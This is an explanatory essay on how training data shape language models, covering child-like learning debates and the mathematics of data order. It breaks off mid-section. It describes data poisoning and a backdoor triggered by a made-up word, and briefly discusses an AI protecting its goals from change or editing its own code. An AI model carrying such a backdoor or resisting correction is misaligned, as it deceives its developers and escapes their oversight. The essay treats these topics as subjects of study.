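# Does Advanced AI Need a Human-Like Education, and What Does Noisy or Hostile Training Data Do to It?

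## How training data shape a learning system

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its abilities and habits. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, they are mostly text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Engineers design the model and its learning procedure, but they don't write down the rules of English grammar, the capital of France or a policy on rudeness for it. The model learns these from the examples, so it matters what the examples contain, in what order they arrive, and whether someone has tampered with them.

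This raises the old question of whether a machine has to learn the way a child does, and the more practical question of what happens when its training data are full of mistakes or contain material an adversary planted. Both answers depend on what a model does with a training example.

### Learning from one example

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the phrase "so long and thanks for", it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In the textbook's simplified example, which has a vocabulary of only four words, "all" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%.

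Training compares this guess with the token that really comes next in the text, say "all". The measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

error = −ln(probability of the correct token)

At 44% the error is 0.82. Had the text gone on with "that", to which the model gave only 8%, the error would have been 2.53, and a model that was certain of the right answer would score zero. The standard procedure, gradient descent, then works out for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions of them) how the error would change if that number went up or down a little. It nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the error:

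new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the error

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Suppose the only parameters were the four scores behind those percentages. One step would raise "all" from 44% to 46% at a learning rate of 0.1, or to 54% at a rate of 0.5. The model learns faster with bigger steps, but each odd sentence also pulls it further off course.

The training procedure treats whatever comes next in the text as the right answer, and it has no separate signal for truth or decency. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn this way, including that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Their last example is "The professor said that he". A model that sees enough sentences like this may come to associate professors with men, through the same mechanism that taught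 it the arithmetic. If a web page gave the square root of 4 as 3, training on that page would move the model towards predicting 3.

### From pretraining to post-training

Developers repeat this step over a very large body of text, in stages. Few publish their data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is a useful case because its developers released most of what went into the models.

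Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage, and it gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. Some of this data was synthetic; the team used its own software to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of text for pretraining.

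Mid-training keeps the same task, predicting the next token, but changes the data. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens, which the team had chosen more carefully: long documents, worked reasoning, code, examples of following instructions, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the practice across the industry and finds much the same ingredients. The survey's explanation is that after trillions of tokens of raw web text, more of it teaches the model little.

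The learning rate usually falls at about this point too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes holding the smaller model's rate at 0.00027 for most of training and cutting it to a tenth of that near the end. Smaller steps reduce the random effect of individual examples and let the model settle. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that developers still choose the length and steepness of the decline largely by trial and error. One drawback is that developers who save the best text for last train the model on it when each example moves the parameters least.

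Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. In part of this stage, the model still learns from examples, which pair instructions with good responses. The rest uses rewards. The model tries something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives an example of the data developers use to make a model less harmful. A user asks how to embezzle money. One reply points out that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the other suggests starting with fake expense reports. A label marks the first reply as preferred, and training shifts the model towards it.

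Abilities and values can each come from either pretraining or post-training, though people often talk as if pretraining supplied the abilities and post-training the values. The K2-Horizon team used post-training mostly to improve the model's abilities. It trained separate copies on search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to abstain from answering), then merged the copies into one model and finished with about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, roughly 2% as much text as the model read in pretraining. The sentence about the professor is in the pretraining data, so the model reads it before post-training teaches it how to behave.

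### Turing's child machine

The comparison with children is as old as the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation, and guessed that its program might need a billion binary digits. At his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need about fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing. He thought a faster method seemed desirable.

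Turing's alternative was to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He described an adult mind as the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was simple ("rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets") and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. If the first child machine learned poorly, the experimenter would change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection, and expected it to be faster.

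Turing did not insist that the machine's education copy a human childhood exactly. The machine would have no legs, so it could not go out to fill the coal scuttle, and other children would laugh at it if it went to school. This did not worry him much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

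Turing also explained why reward and punishment cannot do all the teaching. If they are the only channel, the pupil receives no more information than there are rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a whole poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Most of the instruction would have to pass through what he called "unemotional" channels, such as language. This roughly matches current practice, in which the model learns from text first and reward comes later, except that the model has no teacher to ask during pretraining.

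### What "learning like a child" could mean

People who think an AI should learn like a child mean different things by this. Some mean that it should get the same kind and amount of input as a child, which is a modest number of words, many about things in the same room, along with sights, sounds and touch.

Others mean the order. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, review research that uses language models to study how infants acquire grammar, and describe the child's input as growing more complex with age. Engineers imitate this with a curriculum, a deliberate order of examples, most often from easy to hard. The usual alternative is random order, in which the examples are simply shuffled. (How orderly a child's input really is remains open to dispute. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show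 accelerating returns in word learning*, holds that parents do not typically tune their speech to a child's level.)

A more demanding idea is to give AI an interactive upbringing, with a body and caregivers. The psychologist Laura Schulz argued for this at a symposium, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described in a 2025 account. Babies choose what to look at and when to look away. They pursue their own goals as soon as they can act, and they learn from other people by asking questions, reading gestures and adjusting what they say to what the listener knows. Her colleague Josh Tenenbaum called a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child "the oldest dream" of the field, and traced it to Turing.

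These ideas are easy to separate in practice. A researcher can train a model on shuffled transcripts of parents talking to toddlers without involving a parent or toddler in the training. K2-Horizon's mid-training puts text in a deliberate order, but the text isn't childlike.

The experience might be thought necessary for ability, meaning what the system can do, or for values, meaning what it aims at and what it refuses to do. The embezzlement example shows the difference. A model has to understand what a fake expense report is in order to suggest one, and it needs much the same knowledge to see why it should decline. The claim that a machine without a body can never grasp the word "heavy" is about ability, while the claim that a machine will only care about people if people have cared for it is about values. Someone could hold the second view and still accept that the same machine might be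 a superb mathematician, so evidence against the first claim doesn't count against the second.

### A child's words and a model's words

The usual estimate is that a child has heard 100 million words by early adolescence. The figure comes from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. It multiplies an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, by twelve years to get 24 to 84 million, then rounds up.

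That number is only a rough estimate. Frank puts a child's input at 100,000 to a million words a month, or 14 to 144 million over twelve years. Estimates for the first five years are just as uncertain. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites one range of 6 to 60 million words. According to Warstadt and colleagues, the amount of speech addressed directly to children varies even more, at least tenfold between cultures and social groups.

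For the model, take the larger of the two in the DeepSeek-V4 report, which its developers pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. By OpenAI's rule of thumb a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 25 trillion words:

33 trillion × 0.75 ≈ 25 trillion words

25 trillion ÷ 100 million ≈ 250,000

The model was trained on about 250,000 times as many words as the child heard. The conversion to words is rough because much of the text is computer code or in other languages. With Frank's figures for the child, the ratio could be anywhere from 170,000 to 1.7 million. At 7 million words a year, a child would need about 3.5 million years to hear all the text.

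DeepSeek's developers adjusted the larger model's parameters once per training step, rather than after every sentence. At full batch size, each step averaged the error over 94.4 million tokens, or about 71 million words, which is roughly as much speech as a child hears in a whole childhood. Training took about 350,000 steps.

Turing guessed that teaching a machine would be about the same as teaching a human child. That has turned out badly wrong for the machines people have built, at least, but that doesn't settle whether it has to be wrong. Children also get more than words. A toddler who hears "cup" is usually looking at one, and a word count doesn't include what the child sees.

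### Errors, junk and poison

Web text on this scale contains much that nobody would choose to teach. Separating three kinds of bad data is useful because their effects may differ.

Noise means errors that nobody aimed at the learner. A scanner misreads an old book and "modern" becomes "modem".

Low-quality data are uninformative, repetitive, careless or offensive, whether or not they contain errors. A shop's page that repeats "cheap running shoes" forty times may contain no errors. Researchers often blur the distinction between low quality and error. When Mo and colleagues describe web text as "broad but noisy", they seem to mean junk as much as error.

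Poisoned data are examples that someone plants to make the trained model behave in a certain way. For example, a seller of worthless vitamins might post hundreds of pages of questions and answers in which every answer recommends the vitamins, hoping that a developer's software will collect the pages.

A craftier seller might make the recommendation appear only after a made-up word, such as "velmorin". If the model learns the pattern, it has a backdoor, which is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present. The developer could test the model for months and see nothing wrong if no test included "velmorin".

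Noise and poison differ in intent, but the training step has no access to intent, so a false sentence changes the parameters in the same way whether its author was careless or malicious. The two differ in their pattern across many examples, because careless people make all sorts of mistakes, while a vitamin seller's pages all push in one direction.

### What could settle the matter

The claim that a machine needs a childhood to become capable is the easiest to test, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. If a system that has had nothing like a childhood can do mathematics and write software, then childhood is not necessary for those abilities. A childhood might still make them easier to acquire, and the counterexample does not show whether a machine needs one to acquire values. Arguments from principle are most useful here for identifying assumptions, such as that caring about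 others requires having been cared for, but they cannot show that those assumptions are true of machines.

A theorem about how many false examples a learner can tolerate is proven only for the kinds of learner and false examples it assumes. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained on the web, may meet neither assumption.

People come with a great deal already built in, so findings about children may not apply directly to machines. Frank found that children learn more from each additional stretch of language than from the one before, whereas small language models he trained on 24 million words of speech to children showed no such acceleration.

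Training small models on child-sized data lets researchers control everything the learner hears, which no ethics board would permit with a child. But these models only loosely match real children. Bazin and colleagues point out that researchers typically run a model through the same text three to ten times, and that there is no agreement on what a realistic dataset would contain. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, a study of how models learn one feature of English grammar, Desai and Nair (2026) argue that a giant model trained on the web can show that a piece of grammar is learnable in principle, but is little help in explaining how children learn it.

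The best evidence on how data order, junk data and poisoned data affect a model comes from training two models that differ in only one respect and comparing them, because this isolates causes better than any other method. Such experiments are expensive, so researchers mostly run them on small models, and the results may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. Attack experiments are further limited because they can prove that a danger is real but can't rule it out, since a different attack might succeed.

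Systems in everyday use are the right size and face real users and adversaries, but they have no comparison group. Nobody has a second copy of a commercial model that differs only in having had gentler training, and outsiders do not know what most such models were trained on. Observing these systems gives strong evidence of what they can do but weaker evidence of their values, because a model with a backdoor looks well behaved until someone types its trigger word.

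## Arguments about whether an AI must be brought up like a child

Some researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with a person's broad abilities rather than skill at one task, took Turing's idea of a child machine fairly literally and planned to send theirs to school. Critics replied that a machine without a child's built-in motives would gain little from a child's upbringing. Several of these arguments predate large language models, and some of them have held up better than others.

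### A preschool for machines

*AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) described virtual worlds, loosely modelled on preschools, for teaching and testing early AGI systems. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and ten colleagues, 2012) put that preschool on a longer road map that followed human development from birth to adulthood. A robot or simulated character would start with a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation and a place to kick balls. Other milestones were the grade-school reading curriculum, beginning with picture books, and later attending a real high-school class as a figure on a screen. Another test required a robot to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee.

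The group didn't want an exact copy of a child. It liked the preschool because a young child's day mixes seeing, moving, talking and getting along with others, and because psychologists already had plenty of tests for children. These are reasons to think the route is a good one, but they don't show that it is the only one. As a forecast of the order in which machines would acquire abilities, the map has done badly, since language models now pass school examinations without ever having touched a block. (Making coffee is another matter, because it takes hands.)

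A commenter on the online essay *thought experiments provide a third anchor* credits people who expected human-like AI with predicting that it would need a long education. That prediction was about half right, since training is long but consists mostly of reading.

The older view also extended to values. In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Muehlhauser and Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, debated whether anyone could design a safe AGI. Wang thought no one could, because a machine's intelligence comes mainly from its design but its goals shift with experience. He thought a friendly AI would be the result of "proper education, not proper design", and that researchers would learn how to provide that education by interacting with baby AGIs. He added that even a good education could not guarantee safety, just as parents cannot guarantee that a baby will never become a criminal.

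Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a non-profit institute for AGI safety, replied that a capable agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Education would then improve the agent's methods without changing its goals. Neither of them could test this, because no AGI existed. The two claims are compatible if goals are easy to change at first and become harder to change as the machine becomes more capable, and in that case early education would matter a great deal. One reader of the dialogue worried that people are not especially good at educating children. Another answered that most children turn out average, and a third asked how safe the rest of us would be if an average person had superhuman power.

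### Learning from a fixed pile of data

A separate argument for human-like experience is about ability. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out that a learner can only find what is in its data, however much it has. Their example is the double-slit experiment, whose surprising result about the behaviour of light and matter helped launch quantum physics. An algorithm trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted that result. To learn what its data doesn't contain, a learner has to produce new data by acting.

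Acting isn't always enough either. In a small world that never changes, a program trained by reward settles into repeating the same few moves and sees nothing new. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest adding other learners, because they keep changing the world. A beginner trained only against a grandmaster would never win, so it would never get a reward to learn from, whereas two beginners sometimes beat each other and improve together. This argument supports interaction, but the other learners can all be programs, so it doesn't require parents.

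The double-slit example also proves less than it seems to. The algorithm lacked a fact about the physical world that it could not have found by thinking. In mathematics, a system can work out something new and check it without observing anything. Current models don't learn from fixed data alone, either. In the reward stage of post-training, a model learns from its own attempts, which nobody had written down before, so the limit set by fixed data applies in full only to pretraining.

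In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that a model learns "essentially *nothing*" after a company releases it. Its parameters stay fixed, and when the world changes, engineers gather new data and train again. Users can adapt a model through prompts, but that doesn't change its parameters. Some researchers study models that adjust themselves in use, but Dupoux and colleagues regard these as minor variations on a rigid system. A child, by contrast, learns a whole language while already living in the world.

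They propose a machine with three parts. System A learns by observing, which is roughly what a language model does when it predicts the next token. System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they work out how to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over. System A can't choose what to observe and has trouble telling causes from coincidences, but System B can help by gathering data on whatever System A predicts worst. System B needs an enormous number of attempts, which System A can reduce by predicting what an action will do. System M decides which of the two is running and what it learns from, based on signals such as surprise and uncertainty. Engineers do System M's job for today's language models by training them on a fixed schedule, first on prediction and later on reward.

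System M itself does not learn during the machine's life. Dupoux and colleagues want it built in, because no animal starts life with a randomly wired brain. Babies, for instance, turn towards faces from birth because they have what amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. Dupoux and colleagues would find the machine's initial setup by imitating evolution. An inner loop lets a simulated machine live and learn, and an outer loop adjusts the initial setup according to how well that life went. Each simulated life gives the outer loop only one data point, so the search would take millions of lives.

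In March 2026 they thought that fully autonomous learners of this kind were "probably decades away". They also warned of new dangers: a machine that goes on learning is harder to keep to its intended aims, and a built-in drive such as curiosity could cause unintended behavior, much as human drives sometimes lead to addiction. Their detailed case for learning like a child depends on innate equipment at least as much as on experience. They argue that such learning would make machines more adaptable, but give no reason to think it would make them kind.

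### Viteri's case for nurture

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that for the values of a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (the chips, the design of the network and the learning rule). He asks the reader to imagine an AI trained in a way that matches a human childhood in every relevant respect, perhaps with a loving mother and other children to play with. He expects most people in AI safety to predict that its mind would still be alien, and he disagrees with them.

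One argument is that there are few ways to build a mind that works well. The most capable AI systems use much the same design, and accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal parts, such as detectors for curves. Values are made of concepts, since a machine can't want paperclips without some concept of a paperclip. Viteri concludes that whatever pushes capable minds towards the same concepts should push them towards similar values. On this view, even octopuses would have fairly human values by the time they invented modern AI. They would have needed chip factories and worldwide supply chains, which require cooperation on a huge scale, and Viteri thinks that learning to cooperate with larger groups is closely tied to caring about more of their members.

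The other strand is the "bitter lesson", the idea, well known among AI researchers, that learning from scratch with a lot of computing power works better than building in human knowledge. If nearly all of a model's abilities come from learning, its training data should explain nearly all of what it does. Reading about ancient Rome, for example, is a better way to predict what a language model will write about it than studying the model's parameters.

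The Rome example is persuasive about facts. The step from shared concepts to shared values is much weaker, because two chess players share the concept of checkmate but each wants to checkmate the other. Viteri admits that a civilization of paperclip makers might cooperate well among themselves, and leaves that problem for later. The convergence argument also fits poorly with the title. If competence eventually leads every mind to decent values, a mind raised cruelly would reach them too, and nurture would matter less.

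Viteri answers that any pressure towards good values may take effect too late, because computers are so fast that an AI could have the power to destroy people well before then. He imagines the AI looking back with regret on its teenage years, when it killed them. A good upbringing is meant to make the AI wise before it becomes powerful.

### Levers without machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had objected to such plans long before, in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). It retells a scene from an old science-fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries a lever off the ship's bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too.

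Yudkowsky compares a kind upbringing to a lever, which does nothing without the machinery it is attached to. A kind upbringing works on children because evolution has given them machinery that responds to it. People overlook this machinery because every child they meet has it, and they credit the parenting because its quality varies.

He supports this with an example from biology. An animal that always grows thick fur needs genes for fur, while one that grows it only in the cold also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to the genes. Someone who sees the fur grow when the weather turns cold may think the cold alone caused it. In the same way, "be kind if your parents were kind" is harder to build than "be kind", so a designer who can't build the simple version can't build the conditional one either. A machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips will still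 have that goal after a loving childhood.

Yudkowsky is right that what a learner takes from its surroundings depends on the learner, as his example of sending a lizard to college illustrates. His claim about complexity is weaker. A reader of the essay pointed out that a general rule can be simpler than a restricted one. For example, it takes less code to multiply any two numbers than to multiply any two except 6 and 13. A good enough general learner might therefore pick up kindness from its surroundings without a built-in mechanism for it.

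Yudkowsky also imagined programmers having to write the code for a sullen teenager line by line. Developers don't produce a language model's behaviour that way. Human writing is full of people who return kindness and resent slights, and a model trained on it picks up both patterns. The model may have acquired something like the motives, or only the ability to imitate people who have them. If it can only imitate them, the machinery behind those motives is still missing, and Yudkowsky's objection stands.

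### The chess program in the family home

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical machine that would learn by methods similar to the brain's. He made the same point in an exchange with Viteri beneath the essay, writing that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri objected that the essay was about AIs, Byrnes described one that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself day and night for ten years, using the learning method of the chess program AlphaZero. This AI has the same home and parents as a human child, but it gets only a chess set from them and learns only which positions are good.

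Elsewhere Byrnes makes the point with wolves and chimpanzees. People have raised them from birth with affection and firm boundaries, and the animals have often maimed someone anyway.

Viteri conceded that the programmer must put something in, but thought that a little would be enough. The programmer would shape the loop through which the model interacts with its surroundings, rather than give it rules about right and wrong. In one version, the model receives an observation, writes a summary of its own state and chooses an action, and training then teaches it to predict the next observation from its summary. In another, which Viteri calls the kindergarten phase, several language models send one another messages while each trains on text from the internet. The others would soon stop talking to a model that lied or rambled, and it would miss information that could help it predict its own text.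 Honesty should therefore benefit the model, without anyone having to program it in.

Byrnes replied that these machines still lacked the innate drives essential to a human childhood. Children say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry. A model trained purely to predict would say it wherever people usually say it, and if engineers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal as useless for prediction. If its mother began "How are", it would finish her sentence. Children also play together because they want to, and a programmer who gives a model that desire has built in something innate.

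Byrnes raised a harder case for Viteri to explain: Nicaraguan Sign Language, which arose with its own grammar among people who had no language to copy. He doubted that an untrained network would ever develop a language without examples of human language. Viteri suspected that several networks could, if they first learned to reason on hard mathematical problems and then had a way to communicate, but had no demonstration of this.

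In Byrnes's experience, sociopaths communicate at least as much as anybody else. Viteri agreed that if someone copied a sociopath's brain into an AI, gave it a human-like body, and raised it in a good home, it would grow up to be a sociopath. Viteri then narrowed the claim, proposing that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence. Byrnes answered with examples of people who were both highly competent and cruel, including Hitler.

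Byrnes has the stronger argument. Viteri's narrowed claim is almost impossible to refute, because he doesn't say where the threshold lies and could place any competent villain below it. Still, the remarks about hunger and unfinished sentences apply to a model that only predicts. After post-training, a chatbot that reads "How are you?" answers the question. Byrnes also allowed that a system trained on a great many observations of children might well behave like a child, but he objected that this would be imitation and shouldn't be called an upbringing.

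Some recent proposals use the language of childhood without calling for an AI to be raised in a family. Aydin and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, suggest presenting the training text as first-person experience, in a chosen order, with values included from the start instead of added at the end. *Formal Raising* (2026) builds on their idea and treats intelligence as the outcome of a structured process, but does not require developers to imitate children literally. Because these proposals concern the content and order of data, researchers can test them by training models, as some have begun to do with moral training, whereas nobody can yet run Byrnes's thought experiments.

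### Innate drives plus experience

David Jilk, Seth Herd and two colleagues took a middle position in 2017. They had in mind an AGI modelled on the human brain, and wanted to install basic social drives in it before raising it among people. They thought the drives might serve two purposes, since a machine that seeks company could learn more from people and might also be friendlier towards them. Byrnes's own formula, in a version he last revised in January 2026, is similar, though he calls it somewhat oversimplified:

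suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AGI with good aims

This approach is attractive because it starts from something that exists. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, machines sufficiently like people probably can too. Nobody understands human social drives well enough to write them into a program. Byrnes is trying to, and he expects the answer to involve particular circuits in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He thinks designers might then be able to improve on the human drives, for example by strengthening compassion and weakening pleasure in other people's misfortunes, though he expects side effects.

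In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk later defended the plan as a "devil you know" strategy, since people have thousands of years of experience with the moral development of children and none with the moral development of an alien design. Jilk also prefers a machine with many shifting motives to one with a single fixed goal, because most of us would call a person who mercilessly pursues one goal a sociopath. The drawback is that the grown machine would choose its own goals, as grown children do, though Jilk hopes that preserving humanity would be one of them.

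A commenter on Jilk's essay worried that a mind could be very close to human and still be paranoid or delusional. Laboratories can get rid of the occasional irrational colleague, and a group of people can stop one of its members from seizing power, but these safeguards may not work against a mind that thinks millions of times faster than people do.

Byrnes accepts a version of this. The machine is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and its copy of human drives will be imperfect, so its makers can't assume it will turn out all right just because people with such drives usually do. They would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce a conscience, and no such theory exists yet. This is a serious problem for Jilk, because our experience with humans is only useful if the AI closely resembles them.

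### Whether the lessons would last

Parents often succeed in shaping a child's behaviour while the child lives at home, but after some years in a distant city, the child has the habits and beliefs that suit life there, whether the parents like them or not. Byrnes expects the same of any AGI that keeps learning after its release. Its behaviour would come to depend on its innate disposition and on what works in the real world, and he suggests, as a starting point, that designers mostly forget about its childhood.

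Today's models largely avoid this problem because their parameters don't change in use, so what they learn in training lasts. Dupoux and colleagues criticize them for this same inability to keep learning. A machine built to the A-B-M plan would be more adaptable, but its makers could no longer count on its early lessons to last.

Byrnes thinks childhood would have some effect. People from different cultures still disagree about what a good life is, and severe neglect in infancy can do terrible damage. Given unlimited time, everyone might come to live in whatever way suits their temperament, but an AGI may do something irreversible long before then. It may also be able to edit its own code and make its childhood desires permanent, whether good or bad. Since developers could give a machine a far stranger childhood than any child has had, the effects might be larger than any seen in human families.

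These arguments affect how quickly people should hand over control. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which people guide an AGI firmly at first and then hand over decisions, one limited area at a time, as it matures. If Byrnes is right about continual learning, the machine's own disposition takes over just as people give up control. Developers would have to find out what drives the AGI has, whereas parents can usually assume that a teenager has ordinary human ones.

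### The price of live contact

Suppose someone did work out the drives. Byrnes thinks that raising the machine in a loving family would then probably work, but he doubts that it would be practical. By his rough estimate, computer chips operate about 10 million times as fast as neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than nature at getting the parts to work in parallel, the machine would live through its experience at 1,000 times human speed:

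20 years ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1 week

The people who talk to it can't speed up. Byrnes speaks of thousands of hours of live contact, so take 5,000, which is only about 40 minutes a day over a twenty-year childhood. With people working in shifts around the clock:

5,000 hours ÷ 168 hours in a week ≈ 30 weeks

Live contact turns a one-week job into one of about seven months. Developers seldom get such a job right the first time, and twenty attempts in a row would take more than eleven years with live contact, compared with about five months without it. Byrnes fears that teams that raise their AI in a family would lose the race to teams that have convinced themselves, rightly or wrongly, that this is unnecessary.

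The speed of 1,000 times human speed is a guess, and he says the true figure could be much lower or higher. The argument doesn't need that exact number, because live contact takes more time than everything else combined once the machine runs at more than about 35 times human speed.

A better solution is to use copies of the machine. Ten copies could talk to ten people at once and then merge what they had learned, which would cut the 30 weeks to three. A hundred copies would need about two days. Byrnes thinks this might work nearly as well as one long series of conversations, especially if each copy talked about something different. It seems less promising for anything like a relationship, where later conversations depend on earlier ones, as an apology depends on a quarrel. The time required is therefore the biggest problem for those who think the machine needs attachment from people.

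Byrnes suggests letting the machine learn mainly by watching people, perhaps on YouTube. Videos can run at any speed, and people can label them in advance. The labels might mark which characters deserve admiration, since people tend to copy those they admire. Designers might be able to decide whom the machine looks up to, a choice in which parents of teenagers have little say.

Byrnes draws support from the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that in most cultures adults rarely teach children on purpose. Children can also learn actively while watching, by guessing what will happen next, and can practise alone afterwards. Byrnes would still keep some live interaction, and he isn't sure that the plan would work. The plan also assumes that someone has already built a machine that can admire people. Without that drive, the machine might learn only to predict what kind people do, no matter how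 many it watched.

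## What mathematics says about order, random error and deliberate corruption

The dispute between Viteri and Byrnes remains open, but some narrower questions about training data have exact answers when the learner is simple enough to analyze mathematically. It matters which of these answers also hold for real language models.

### Two textbooks

*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal student with two textbooks, A and B. The student can reread both until rereading changes nothing, the books never contradict each other, and learning one never requires forgetting the other. The student ends up with the same knowledge whether they finish A before B, alternate chapters, or shuffle all the pages together, and only the number of pages still matters.

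*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a linear learner, whose predictions are weighted sums of its inputs, as it is trained on one task after another. Each task acts as a geometric projection, which removes the part of the learner's error that the task's examples can reveal and leaves the rest unchanged.

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Picture the model's error as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Skill A reveals only the horizontal part of the error, so mastering A removes that part. Skill B reveals only the part along a diagonal, at 45 degrees to the horizontal. Suppose the error starts as (0, 1), which is one unit straight up:

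A then B: (0, 1) → (0, 1) → (−0.5, 0.5), length 0.71

B then A: (0, 1) → (−0.5, 0.5) → (0, 0.5), length 0.50

Studying A first changes nothing, because there is no horizontal error to remove. Studying B then removes the diagonal part of the error but creates a horizontal error of 0.5. This leaves the model worse at A than when it started, a small example of what researchers call forgetting. If the model studies B first, studying A then removes the horizontal error.

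Each further pass through both skills in the same order halves each error. After ten passes, the errors are only about 0.0014 and 0.0010, so in this example the order of the skills matters only when training is short.

The angle matters too. After one pass, the two end points lie this far apart, for a starting error of length 1:

distance = cos(angle) × sin(angle)

The distance is greatest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.5. It is zero for identical skills and for unrelated skills, which are at right angles. Order therefore matters most for skills that partly overlap.

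A learner that sees each task only once has less protection. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines a strategy of always moving to a very different task next. This often beats a random order, but for some specially built collections of tasks, a single pass leaves a substantial error however many tasks there are. Random order is safer, at least in the linear model. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026), if one solution fits all the tasks, random order keeps the expected error on tasks already seen to at most 10/k times the squared distance from the starting point to that solution, where k is the number of tasks. After 1,000 tasks, that limit is 1% of the squared distance.

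### Order in real training runs

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas in 761 training runs on 12 language models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. The examples were worked solutions to competition problems in algebra, calculus, geometry and combinatorics. They trained copies of a model on the same two skills, either one after the other, in both orders, or shuffled together, and tested each copy on both.

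The largest effect of order was a difference of 6.2 percentage points in the combined score on the two skills, in favour of combinatorics before algebra. The team then repeated the experiment twice. One repeat gave a difference of 1.0 point in favour of algebra first, and the other gave 1.5 points in favour of combinatorics first. The original result was the largest of six, and picking the largest of several noisy results exaggerates the effect. If a team tries six equally good recipes, the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 2.5 standard deviations on average through luck alone, and with a hundred recipes the gap is about five.

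More data helped more reliably. Doubling the examples of a skill from 311 to 622 raised its score by 4.6 points on average, and all four skills improved. Shuffling the examples of two skills together also worked better than teaching one skill after the other. It raised their combined score by 4.8 points, or 2.4 points per skill, about half the gain from doubling the data. Roughly three-quarters of that advantage came from the skill taught first, which the models partly forgot while learning the second.

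In the linear model, the difference between two schedules combines one effect that grows in proportion to the number of training steps with another that grows with its square. If the two have opposite signs, the faster-growing effect eventually outweighs the other and the result reverses. The result did reverse in the algebra and combinatorics runs, where algebra first was 11.2 points ahead at one stage and 11.6 points behind at a later one, before the gap became too small to distinguish from noise. The difference changed sign during training for all four pairs of skills the team tracked. This may explain why studies of curricula disagree so much, since a study that measures only at the end of training captures a single point on such a curve.

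### Books that contradict each other

When sources disagree, rereading them does not remove the effect of order. Suppose book A gives a quantity as 0 and an equally long book B gives it as 1. A linear learner trained on the shuffled pages settles on 0.5, while one trained on A and then B ends at 1, however many times the pair is repeated.

Chen and colleagues created such a conflict by splitting a set of mathematics problems into two halves, one with correct answers written as numerals and the other with correct answers spelled out in words. Training models on one half and then the other, instead of shuffling them together, made almost no difference to how many problems the models solved, but it raised the share of correct answers in the style taught last by about 27 points. In a harsher version, where every answer in one half had 1 added to it, that share was 41% with shuffling and 87% with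 separate stages. The effect disappeared when the team specified the style in each question.

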